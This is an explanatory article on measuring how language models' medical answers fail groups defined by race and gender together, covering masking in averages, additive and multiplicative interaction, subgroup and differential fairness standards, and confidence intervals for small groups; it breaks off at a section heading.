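# Intersectional error analysis in medical question answering: testing race and gender together

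## Medical question answering and how its errors are broken down by group

Intersectional error analysis measures how often a system fails groups defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women, in addition to comparing Black people with White people and women with men. The name comes from American legal scholarship of the late 1980s. Computer scientists applied the idea to face-analysis software in the 2010s, and researchers now use it to test how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer medical questions.

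Medical question answering is a task in which a model answers a clinical question by picking an option, saying yes or no, or writing free text. Many of the questions take the form of a vignette, a short written patient case that ends in a question. Here is an invented one:

> A 34-year-old Black woman comes to the emergency department with severe pain in her right side. It began three hours ago, comes in waves and spreads to the groin. She has no fever, normal kidney function and no allergies. A scan shows a small stone on its way from the kidney to the bladder. What should the doctor give her for the pain?

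The words "Black woman" are the vignette's profile, meaning the race and gender (or other identity) written into it. Outside pregnancy, doctors treat kidney stone pain the same way whatever the patient's race or gender, usually starting with an anti-inflammatory drug. If a model recommends that drug for a White man but only paracetamol for this patient, the difference is due to either the profile or chance.

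### What counts as an error

If the vignette comes with four options (an anti-inflammatory drug, an antibiotic, a muscle relaxant, or nothing until a specialist arrives), a computer can mark the answer by comparing the chosen letter with the answer key. Any other letter is an error. Many of these questions come from medical exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions from four public collections. On the 1,273 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the models scored between 67.5% and 94.7%, against a human pass mark of 60%. Even the top score leaves about 67 wrong answers, and the percentage doesn't show which patients those answers concern.

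The same case can end with a narrower question, such as whether the patient should get strong pain relief now. The right answer here is yes, so a "no" wrongly refuses treatment. In other cases, a wrong "yes" causes a different harm, such as giving an opioid to someone who does not need one. A single error rate for yes/no questions can therefore mix two kinds of harm. Some collections also allow "maybe". In PubMedQA, one of the four that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, the model answers a published study's research question from its abstract.

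Free text is the hardest format to mark and the closest to how people use chatbots. A reply to the kidney-stone vignette could name the right drug and still do harm, for example by leaving out that a fever with a stone is an emergency. With no answer letter to compare, a person or a model has to read each reply. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a separate language model to judge whether each reply matched the reference answer. When they withheld the options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, so a good exam score is weak evidence of how well a model answers without options.

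Comparing answers with a reference answer also detects only some kinds of harm. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, asked people to read long answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, and look for six kinds of bias. These included inaccuracy for some groups, stereotyped language, failure to challenge a biased premise in the question, and withholding information or resources from some groups. On one mixed set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and health equity specialists in 22.0%. An error rate for free-text answers therefore depends on the raters' judgement, unlike a multiple-choice score.

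### Wrong answers and changed answers

An answer is wrong when it departs from the answer key or from good practice. Studies of bias often report only a separate measurement, which is whether the model's answer to the same vignette changes when the patient's profile changes. A model that prescribes antibiotics for every kidney stone is wrong every time, but its answer never changes. If a model picks the wrong drug for a White man and the right one for a Black woman, its answer has changed, but the second answer is better than the first.

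Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put each of six race-and-gender descriptions before 150 licensing questions and compared the answers with those to the plain versions. Across six models, the answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The researchers note that this figure does not measure whether the new answers were correct. For a question about a woman with double vision, one model switched from option A to option B under four of the six descriptions, which counts as four changes whichever option is correct. The added text in that question also described a 45-year-old patient, a White man in one version, directly before a sentence about a 25-year-old woman, so the model may have been reacting to the contradiction.

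Models also change their answers when the question stays the same. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues ran their models at a setting that adds randomness to each reply, so some of the 20.3% would probably have appeared without any profile. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a measurement in which six models reversed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when researchers re-ran the same prompt. They argue that a study should measure this noise floor first and count changes as bias only if they exceed it.

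A change above the floor can still be medically appropriate. A doctor would normally ask a 34-year-old woman, but not a man, for a pregnancy test before ordering the scan in the vignette. A high rate of change also doesn't imply a gap, meaning a difference between two groups (or between the best and worst of several) on one measure such as accuracy. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency cases, then switched the patient's gender and first name. One model, Nemotron-3-Super, changed its rating in 43.8% of the pairs, but the changes went against men almost exactly as often as against women, so comparing the average ratings for men and women would hardly reveal them.

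### Two sources of group data

To compare groups, a researcher needs answers about patients from each group and can get them in two ways. One is an identity swap, which many papers call a counterfactual test, where the researcher changes only the profile in a vignette and compares the model's answers. The design comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers identical résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names and counted the callbacks. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews presented each case under eight profiles, four races by two sexes, and kept every other word the same. Because every profile gets every vignette, the groups are the same size and have the same illnesses, and a researcher can make a group of Black women as large as the budget allows.

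Swapping the patient's race or gender can make a question less realistic, and some cases, such as a pregnancy complication, cannot sensibly be swapped to a man. How the question signals identity also matters, because a model may respond differently to the label "Black" than to a name that readers associate with Black patients.

Records of real patients show the cases a hospital actually sees and often what happened afterwards, so a researcher can check a model's answer against the outcome. But the size of each group depends on whom the hospital treated. Combined groups, meaning people who share two or more attributes, are smaller than the groups defined by just one of those attributes. If a fifth of the patients are Black and half of those are women, Black women make up a tenth of the records, and error rates for small groups vary more by chance. The groups also differ in age and illness,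 so a worse result for one group may reflect harder cases.

A study can combine the two sources. For EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews built vignettes from the emergency records of a Boston hospital and invented first names, since the records contain none. This produced 9,346 pairs that differ in gender and name. They left 22 cases unpaired because the complaint occurs in only one sex.

### From employment law to face-analysis software

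The argument for examining race and gender together predates language models by decades. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) attacked what she called the single-axis framework, the habit of treating race and sex as separate categories of discrimination. She drew her main examples from American court cases. In the best known, five Black women sued General Motors over its rule that the last people hired were the first laid off.

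The employment figures appear in the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the St. Louis plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 workers, and nearly all of these women had been hired that year. The layoffs of January 1974 cut the workforce by about a quarter and removed every Black woman except the janitor.

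The trial court would not hear this as a claim about Black women. It allowed a case for race discrimination or for sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The judge found no past sex discrimination for the layoff rule to carry forward, because General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Crenshaw pointed out that those women were White. The judge told the plaintiffs to pursue their race claim by joining another suit against the company, then dismissed their case when the judge in that suit refused to merge the two. The appeals court did not fully accept this reasoning and upheld the decision only in part. The case is a less clear example than retellings suggest of a failure missed by checking race and sex separately. The trial court thought the race claim viable, so it had found no problem only on sex, and the company conceded that it had kept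 women off most assembly-line work until 1970.

Crenshaw's second case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, had a statistical problem that also occurs in medical data. The court let the plaintiff use only figures on Black women, who were too few for any pattern to prove discrimination. Promoting two of them would have closed the shortfall in supervisors.

Crenshaw concluded from these cases that the experience of Black women "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". She was writing about lived experience and legal remedies, but researchers can calculate whether the same is true of error rates. A well-known audit of face-analysis software provides the numbers needed for this calculation.

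Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing photo collections held very few darker-skinned women: one US government set had 500 people, of whom 4.4%, or 22, were darker-skinned women. So the two researchers assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a dermatologist settling each person's skin type on a six-point scale. Overall accuracy looked respectable, at 87.9% to 93.7%. The error rates for the four combined groups did not:

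| Program (tested in 2017) | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Additive prediction for darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 7.7% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 5.9% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 18.8% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. An additive prediction is the result a combined group would have if the separate effects of each attribute were summed. For IBM, the baseline is the 0.3% error rate for lighter men. Darker skin adds 11.7 percentage points among men, and being a woman adds 6.8 among lighter-skinned people, so the prediction for darker women is 18.8%. Their actual error rate was 34.7%. The 15.9-point difference between the actual result and the additive prediction is called the interaction. Poor photographs do not seem to explain the pattern. Among the South African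 portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces, Microsoft's program made no errors on three of the groups but misclassified 23.8% of the darker women.

*Gender Shades* tested 2017 software on photographs, so its results can't be used to judge how a language model treats a patient. Good overall accuracy hid the software's failures, but a single-attribute analysis, which compares groups defined by one attribute, such as all women against all men, would have detected a problem. Error rates differed by 8.1 to 20.6 points between men and women, and by 11.8 to 19.2 points between lighter and darker faces. However, such an analysis would have misidentified which groups the software failed on. Face++ performed poorly on darker skin overall, yet it made fewer errors on darker men than on any other group.

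Most fairness studies still consider one attribute at a time. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) examined 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms and found that seven reported results on more than one attribute. In medicine, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published between 2021 and 2024. Sixteen tested for gender bias and eleven for racial or ethnic bias. Three tested combinations of attributes, and all three reported disparities, but three published studies are weak evidence of how common such disparities are.

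### Three claims to keep apart

When someone writes that a model fails Black women in particular, the sentence can mean any of three things:

1. **Worst result.** Black women have the highest error rate of all the combined groups.
2. **Worse than additive.** Their error rate is higher than the separate effects of race and gender would add up to.
3. **Failure behind clean checks.** The model fails Black women while the comparison by race and the comparison by gender both look fine.

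A group can have the highest error rate even when race and gender don't interact. In a hypothetical example, a model errs on 2% of vignettes about White men, 5% about White women and 6% about Black men. If the effects of race and gender simply add, the model should err on 9% of vignettes about Black women. At exactly 9%, Black women have the highest error rate, but there is no interaction. At 7%, their rate is still the highest, though it is below the additive prediction. At 14%, their rate is the highest and also exceeds the additive prediction, but with equal numbers in each group, comparing error rates by race or gender alone would already have shown a gap, as it would have in *Gender Shades*.

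A group's error rate can also be higher than the additive prediction without being the highest of all the groups. If the error rates are 10% for White men, 4% for White women and 8% for Black men, the additive prediction for Black women is 2%. An actual rate of 6% would be three times the prediction but still lower than the rate for either group of men. Wang and colleagues describe the remaining possibility, a classifier that is fair by gender and by race but unfair to a group defined by both. This can happen only if the classifier does well enough on other people of the same gender and on other people of the same race to offset that group's errors in the averages.

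## How averages over race and over gender can hide errors in a combined group

That offset is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a test covers only Black and White patients, and only women and men. The error rate for women is then a weighted average of the rates for Black women and White women:

> E(women) = w × E(Black women) + (1 − w) × E(White women)

The error rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women and other women, weighted by each group's share of the questions about women. The rate for Black patients likewise averages the rates for Black women and Black men. An average always lies between the highest and lowest rates that go into it, so a single-attribute rate can never be worse than the rate of the worst combined group. Masking occurs when averaging a combined group with other groups hides its failure.

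### Errors that cancel out

Take a hypothetical test with four groups of equal size and these error rates:

| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| White | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Black and White together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An auditor finds no gap between women and men or between Black and White patients, even though the model errs three times as often on Black women as on White women or Black men.

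As an extreme case, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, described an imaginary program that approves every Black man and every White woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, the program approves half the men, half the women, half the Black people and half the White people, but no Black women. They called this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, though they stress that it can also happen by accident. They found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reviewing later experiments, describes such violations as pervasive. Neither source tested medical questions, so estimating how often medical models behave this way requires evidence from pain vignettes, exam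 questions and patient records.

### When only one group fails

Now take a test of 1,000 questions in which Black patients are a minority and the model does badly on Black women alone:

| Group | Questions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 21 | 35% |
| Black men | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| White women | 440 | 66 | 15% |
| White men | 440 | 66 | 15% |
| All women | 500 | 87 | 17.4% |
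| All men | 500 | 75 | 15% |
| All Black patients | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| All White patients | 880 | 132 | 15% |

Black women make up 12% of the women, so the error rate for all women is 0.12 × 35 + 0.88 × 15 = 17.4%. The gap between women and men is 2.4 points, so an auditor who tolerates gaps of up to five points would pass the model on gender.

The comparison by race shows a gap of 10 points, half the 20-point difference between Black women and everyone else. It also makes the problem appear to affect Black patients in general, although the model does as well on Black men as on White patients. A developer who responded by adding training examples about Black patients in general might use half of them on men, who were not affected.

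The same reasoning works for any numbers. If three groups share one error rate and the rate for Black women is d points higher, the gender gap equals d times the share of women who are Black, and the race gap equals d times the share of Black patients who are women. Both gaps are therefore always above zero. Women are usually about half of the patients of any race, so the race gap will usually be about half of d, which makes a large failure limited to Black women hard to miss completely.

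Averages would hide a failure more easily if the attributes were rarer. Suppose a tenth of deaf patients are Indigenous and a tenth of Indigenous patients are deaf. If a model's error rate is 20 percentage points higher for deaf Indigenous patients and the same for everyone else, the gap between deaf and hearing patients is only two points, as is the gap between Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients.

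### What complete masking requires

Counting errors instead of rates shows when averages by race and by gender completely hide a combined group's extra errors. If Black women have six more errors than they would at the model's overall error rate, women as a whole match that rate only if White women have six fewer. Black patients as a whole match it only if Black men also have six fewer. White men must then have six more for men and White patients to match the overall rate too.

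In an identity swap the groups are the same size, so equal numbers of errors mean equal rates. If both comparisons come out exactly even, White men must do just as badly as Black women. An identity swap with two races and two genders can't produce a model that fails Black women alone and still shows no gap at all by race or by gender. (It can produce gaps too small for an auditor to notice.)

Patient records are different because the groups vary in size. With the group sizes from the 1,000-question test and an overall error rate of 15%, the model could make 15 errors on Black women (25%), 3 on Black men (5%), 60 on White women (13.6%) and 72 on White men (16.4%). The error rates for Black patients, White patients, women and men would then all be exactly 15%, despite the much higher rate for Black women. The rates for White women and White men stay close to 15% because six errors among 440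 questions change a rate by only about 1.4 percentage points. In data like these, the sign of masking would be a surprisingly low error rate for Black men.

Unequal group sizes can also reverse a comparison. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, give an invented example about university admissions, with figures adapted from a real comparison of kidney-stone treatments. Among applicants of race 1, the university admits 93.1% of gender A and 86.7% of gender B. Among applicants of race 2, it admits 73.0% and 68.8%. Gender A does better in both races, but overall the university admits 78.0% of gender A and 82.6% of gender B. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because 77% of gender B's applicants belong to race 1, which has the higher admission rates, compared with 25% of gender A's. An auditor who looked only at gender would wrongly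 conclude that gender A is disadvantaged. Identity swaps have an advantage over patient records here because they produce groups of equal size, which rules out the reversal.

### Additive prediction and interaction

With White men as the baseline, the additive prediction and the interaction for Black women are:

> Additive prediction = E(Black men) + E(White women) − E(White men)
>
> Interaction = E(Black women) − additive prediction

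In the 1,000-question test, the prediction is 15 + 15 − 15 = 15%, and the interaction is 20 points. In the test with four equal groups, the prediction is 10 + 10 − 30 = −10%, and the interaction is 40 points. An actual error rate can't be negative, but the prediction is only a baseline for comparison and doesn't have to be a result a model could produce.

The interaction is also 40 points if we start from Black women as the baseline and predict the rate for White men, because the formula adds the error rates of those two groups and subtracts those of the other two. A positive interaction therefore doesn't show which group a model fails, so readers also need the four error rates.

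Health researchers often call the interaction the excess intersectional disparity. *Intersectional equity in health care*, a study of northern Sweden, used it to compare how women with little education and men with more education used health services. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico*, a 2026 analysis of census records for 10.7 million people, found that 19.8% of Indigenous women with a disability had no social security, against an additive prediction of 18.2%. That interaction of 1.6 percentage points was the largest among the groups with more than one disadvantage. Indigenous men with a disability had a smaller interaction, 0.6 points, but a higher share of them, 22.1%, had no social security.

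### Differences and ratios can disagree

The effects of race and gender can be combined by adding or by multiplying. In the earlier example with error rates of 2% for White men, 5% for White women and 6% for Black men, the additive prediction for Black women was 9%. The rate for White women is 2.5 times the rate for White men, and the rate for Black men is three times it, so multiplying predicts a rate 7.5 times as high for Black women, or 15%. If their observed error rate is 14%, it is higher than the additive prediction and slightly lower than the multiplicative one.

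Using correct answers instead of errors changes the conclusion from ratios again. The three groups' accuracy is 98%, 95% and 94%. Multiplying the accuracy ratios predicts 91.1% for Black women, well above their actual 86%. With differences, the interaction is five points for both errors and correct answers, but with opposite signs.

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, show the same conflict in real data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Adding the effects predicts a risk of 1.5% for people exposed to both, and multiplying them predicts 5.8%, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's program did far worse on darker-skinned women than adding the effects predicts,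 but multiplying the ratios predicts an impossible error rate of 284%.

VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both attributes affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of two scales, differences or ratios. Reporting "an interaction between race and gender" without naming the scale is therefore not very informative. They recommend checking both scales and give a practical reason to always include differences. In the lung cancer data, asbestos raised the risk by about 3.6 percentage points among smokers and 0.6 among non-smokers. Removing asbestos from a hundred smokers' homes would therefore prevent more cancers than removing it from a hundred non-smokers' homes, even though the ratio is larger among non-smokers. For medical questions, a difference gives the number of extra wrong answers per hundred, which is closer to what patients experience than a ratio is.

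### Subgroup fairness

Researchers have also written formal standards that a model must meet for combined groups. The best known is subgroup fairness, from Kearns and colleagues. It sets a tolerance, γ (gamma), and requires for every group on a list that:

> group's share of the population × distance between the group's rate and the overall rate ≤ γ

The original version compares how often a program says yes. A second version compares false positives, which in medical question answering would be wrong yeses among questions whose right answer is no. That version would keep unnecessary treatment apart from wrongly refused treatment. The same formula also works for plain error rates. For Black women in the 1,000-question test, the steps are:

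1. The overall error rate is 162 out of 1,000, or 16.2%.
2. The rate for Black women is 35%, which is 18.8 points higher.
3. Black women's share of the questions is 60 out of 1,000, or 0.06.
4. The product is 0.06 × 0.188 = 0.0113.

No other combined or single-attribute group scores higher, so the model passes at any tolerance of 0.0113 or more. At the overall error rate, the model would have made about 9.7 errors on Black women, but it made 21. Dividing the 11.3 extra errors by 1,000 questions gives the score of 0.0113.

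Multiplying by group size can let a model pass despite a high error rate in a small group. If the four groups had 250 questions each and the same error rates, the overall rate would be 20% and the score for Black women would be 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. With a tolerance of 0.02, the model would fail that test but pass the original one, although the error rate for Black women is 35% in both. With a tolerance of 0.05, the model could get all 60 questions about Black women wrong and still pass. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) notes that a group whose share of the population is below the tolerance has essentially no protection.

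Kearns and colleagues included group size because nobody can reliably estimate the error rate of a tiny group, so their standard lets an auditor overlook groups that are small enough. Foulds and colleagues accept this statistical reasoning but object that the standard gives least weight to minorities, whom an intersectional standard should protect. Himmelreich and colleagues add that it rewards developers for collecting less data on a group the model fails, because shrinking that group's share of the data improves the score. The standard is useful for measuring how many extra errors a failure causes in total, but it is a poor guide to how risky the model is for a Black woman who uses it.

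### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues proposed a standard that leaves group size out. They started from a guideline in American employment law, the 80% rule, which treats it as evidence of discrimination if one group's chance of a favourable outcome is less than four-fifths of another's. Differential fairness applies the idea to every pair of combined groups and every possible outcome, and replaces the fixed 80% with an adjustable limit, ε (epsilon):

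> e^(−ε) ≤ group A's rate ÷ group B's rate ≤ e^ε

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At ε = 0 all groups must have identical rates, and ε = 0.223 corresponds to the 80% rule. The original version covers outcomes such as getting a loan. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extended it to true-positive and false-positive rates, and the same approach applies to error rates.

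In the 1,000-question test, the highest error rate divided by the lowest is 35 ÷ 15 = 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. Correct answers are also an outcome, and their ratio is 85 ÷ 65 = 1.31, which has a logarithm of 0.27. The model's ε is the larger of the two logarithms, 0.85. The model fails the 80% rule on either figure, and would still fail if only six questions instead of 60 involved Black women, provided the error rate for Black women stayed the same.

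A limit on ε for the combined groups also applies to each single attribute. In the same test, ε is 0.15 for gender and 0.51 for race, both below 0.85. Foulds and colleagues proved that this always holds, because the rate for a single attribute is an average of the combined groups' rates, and an average cannot be more extreme than the rates that go into it. Limits on the single attributes do not cover the combined groups, however, since with four equal groups and complete masking, ε is 0 for both gender and race but 1.10 for the combined groups.

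Ratios also have problems. Error rates of 0.1% and 0.3% produce the same ε as rates of 10% and 30%, unless the auditor counts other outcomes that differ more. If one group has no errors, the ratio is infinite. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to every count, but *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) still names sparse data as the standard's main weakness. *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records* (Andrews, Shah and Cheng, 2023) applied both standards to the words doctors used about patients and set the limit on ε at 0.01. That allows rates to differ by a factor of only about 1.01, so nearly any real data would fail.

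In medicine, some outcomes should differ between groups, as with the pregnancy test before a scan. For these cases, Foulds and colleagues offer a version of their measure that compares groups only within a relevant category, such as a university department or, in a hospital, a diagnosis. Comparing error rates instead of outcomes avoids much of this problem if the answer key already reflects the medical difference.

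Neither standard measures interaction. The table compares the two tests above with a third, in which four equal groups have error rates of 2%, 5%, 6% and 9%, so that race and gender simply add up:

| Test | Gender gap | Race gap | Interaction | Subgroup fairness score | Differential fairness (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal groups, complete masking | 0 points | 0 points | 40 points | 0.025 | 1.10 |
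| 1,000 questions, only Black women fail | 2.4 points | 10 points | 20 points | 0.011 | 0.85 |
| Four equal groups, additive effects | 3 points | 4 points | 0 points | 0.010 | 1.50 |

The test in which race and gender do not interact has the worst ε. A high score on either standard shows that the groups differ, but not how race and gender combine to produce the difference.

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They generated five sets of 10,000 artificial loan decisions, with no bias, bias on one attribute, additive bias, an interaction alone, or additive bias plus an interaction. Subgroup fairness and several ratio measures gave higher scores to the additive data than to the interaction-only data. That ranking is weak evidence because it depends on how strong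 the researchers made each effect. The interaction-only data also doesn't fit their definition of purely intersectional discrimination, which requires single-attribute effects to be zero. Their interaction term acts only on people with both attributes, but this shifts the average for each attribute too. Their other result is more secure. Every measure rose when they strengthened either the additive effects or the interaction, so an auditor who sees only the score can't tell which one caused it.

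A model that answers 40% of every group's questions incorrectly would also meet both standards. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest checking instead whether accuracy reaches a minimum level in every group.

### Where to stop dividing groups

The rate for Black women is also an average, over rich and poor, young and old. Testing race and gender together could therefore miss a failure among older Black women, just as testing race alone could miss a failure among Black women. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that researchers who equate fairness with equal rates across groups must either keep dividing groups until they reach individuals or stop earlier and choose which groups to protect. Thirty yes/no attributes produce more than a billion combined groups, many of them empty. Stopping earlier leaves some groups out, which was the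 original objection to testing race and gender separately.

Kong gives the example of a hiring program trained on a company's past employees. Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees did well at the company, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did not, so the program learns to prefer the first group. The statistics alone can't show whether the second group needs protection or whether its record is a coincidence.

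Kearns and colleagues had already accepted that nobody can demand equal treatment for every conceivable group. Any imperfect model is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong. They therefore limit the standard to groups that a reasonably simple rule can define, such as a combination of listed attributes, and ask for enough data to check them. Finding the worst group among a great many combinations is hard in theory, but ordinary learning methods often manage it, and the researchers did so with 18 attributes. (With two races and two genders, an auditor can simply compare the four rates.)

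Kong replies that requiring enough data excludes the smallest minorities, some of whom are scarce in the data because of past discrimination. Data can also lack a group altogether. Kong cites a nonbinary traveller whose body an airport scanner flagged whether the operator pressed "male" or "female". The system had no nonbinary category, so an auditor using its records could not have calculated an error rate for nonbinary people. Kong also objects to testing only the attributes that the law protects, because this would leave out people whose claims the law has not yet recognised, and notes that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly recent.

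*Intersectional Fairness* (2023) proposes examining groups at every level at once, from single attributes to the finest combinations, and uses the fact that fairness at the finest level guarantees fairness at the levels above. An auditor then doesn't have to choose a level, but still has to choose the attributes. The finest groups also have the least data. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 combined groups from six attributes relevant to European discrimination law, excluding age.

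Wang and colleagues give different advice for training and testing. For training, they advise using knowledge of the subject to choose attributes, then checking the choice by experiment. When they split the census category "Asian Pacific Islander" into finer groups such as Hmong and Cambodian, different algorithms worked best with different levels of detail, in ways that were hard to predict. For testing, they advise using all known groups. This is sensible, but it leaves no rule for when to stop dividing groups, and *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) still lists the lack of such a rule as an open criticism of subgroup fairness.

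The missing rule matters much more when a developer declares a model fair than when a researcher reports a disparity, because the tests behind a claim of fairness cover only the attributes someone chose to record. If a model reliably errs twice as often on questions about Black women as on questions about any other group tested, results from untested groups wouldn't overturn that finding, although a finer breakdown might show that most of the errors concern older Black women.

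## Why small groups give unreliable error rates

In the 1,000-question test, the 35% error rate for Black women came from 21 errors on 60 questions. Another 60 similar questions could easily have produced 15 errors or 27, which would have made the rate 25% or 45%. The smaller the group, the further chance can move its measured error rate from the model's real one. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* that evaluation is therefore least accurate for minorities, for whom models also tend to perform least consistently. In their example, a set of US census records included so few older Black people that a model's measured accuracy for them was badly wrong.

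### How far a measured rate can miss

Suppose a model would get 85% of questions about Black women right if a researcher could ask an endless supply of them. A real test contains only some of those questions, and it may happen to contain easy or hard ones. With 25 questions, about 19 tests in 20 would give between 18 and 24 correct answers, so the measured accuracy could be anything from 72% to 96%. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. For a true accuracy p and n questions, the usual 95% margin is:

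> margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| Questions about the group | 95% margin at a true accuracy of 85% |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±14.0 points |
| 100 | ±7.0 points |
| 400 | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. The group's share of the test doesn't affect the margin, so 25 questions about Black women give the same 14-point margin whether the test has 100 questions or 100,000.

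### Confidence intervals for a few dozen questions

A researcher doesn't know the true accuracy and has to estimate it from the score. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of tests. The textbook method puts the measured accuracy into the margin formula. For 21 correct answers out of 25, or 84%, this gives a range of 69.6% to 98.4%.

This works well with thousands of questions and badly with 25, because the score determines both the centre of the interval and its width. A model that happens to score very high gets a very narrow interval, just when the score is most likely to be flattering. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true accuracy whose own 95% margin reaches the observed score. If the true accuracy were 94%, for example, 21 correct answers out of 25 would fall just outside the margin, so the interval ends just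 below 94%. With z = 1.96, the formula is:

> (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is now the measured accuracy.

| Correct out of 25 | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 69.6% to 98.4% | 65.3% to 93.6% |
| 24 | 88.3% to 103.7% | 80.5% to 99.3% |
| 25 | 100% to 100% | 86.7% to 100% |

The textbook method gives an interval that extends above 100% in the second row and one with zero width in the third. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would score 24 or 25 about 9% of the time, and the textbook interval would then exclude 85%. Overall, the textbook interval contains the true accuracy in about 90% of such tests, compared with 96% for Wilson's.

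Researchers who evaluate language models disagree about how much this matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook method, but for large question sets, and suggests that new ones contain at least 1,000 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one, since both are as easy to calculate and perform no worse on large tests. They also note that a large benchmark doesn't help once researchers split it into small parts, as they do in an intersectional analysis.

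Another popular method, the bootstrap, draws thousands of new samples from the observed answers and measures how much the result varies. If all 25 answers were correct, every new sample is also 100% correct, so the method again gives a margin of error of zero. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods on simulated and real tests of up to 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every case. Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for right-or-wrong answers and will not report statistics for fewer than 15 items, though that cutoff is partly a judgement call.

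None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the marking. When a language model grades free-text answers, researchers often check that it agrees with human markers on a sample and then treat its grades as correct. Arawjo's simulations show that this can produce false differences between groups even when agreement is high. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A marker that is slightly harsher on answers about Black women would create a gap, and adding more questions would only make that gap look more certain.

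### How many questions a comparison needs

A comparison of two groups contains the sampling error of both. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models that also works for two groups of patients. If each group has its own questions, a 5% significance threshold and 80% power require:

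> questions per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80% takes about 900 questions per group. Detecting a fall to 75% takes about 250, and detecting a fall to 65%, the size of the failure in the 1,000-question test, takes about 70. If Black women make up 6% of a hospital's records, getting 900 records from Black women means collecting 15,000 records in total.

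Adding questions about larger groups barely reduces the margin of error when comparing them with a small group. With 60 questions about Black women and 440 about White women, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 9.6 percentage points at 85% accuracy. With an unlimited number of questions about White women, it would still be 9.0.

With 50 questions per group, a test would miss the fall from 85% to 80% nine times out of ten. The observed gap would have to be about 15 points, three times the real one, to be statistically significant. Small studies that report a significant gap therefore tend to exaggerate it, and failing to find a gap in a small study is only weak evidence that none exists.

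This affects the claim that a model fails a combined group while both single-attribute checks look clean. In the 1,000-question test, the model passed the gender check because its gap was 2.4 points, within the tolerance of five. But the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 7 points, so the data can't confirm that the real gap is under five. To show that a check is clean, the auditor needs an interval that lies wholly within the tolerance, because finding no significant difference isn't enough.

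### The largest gap grows with the number of groups

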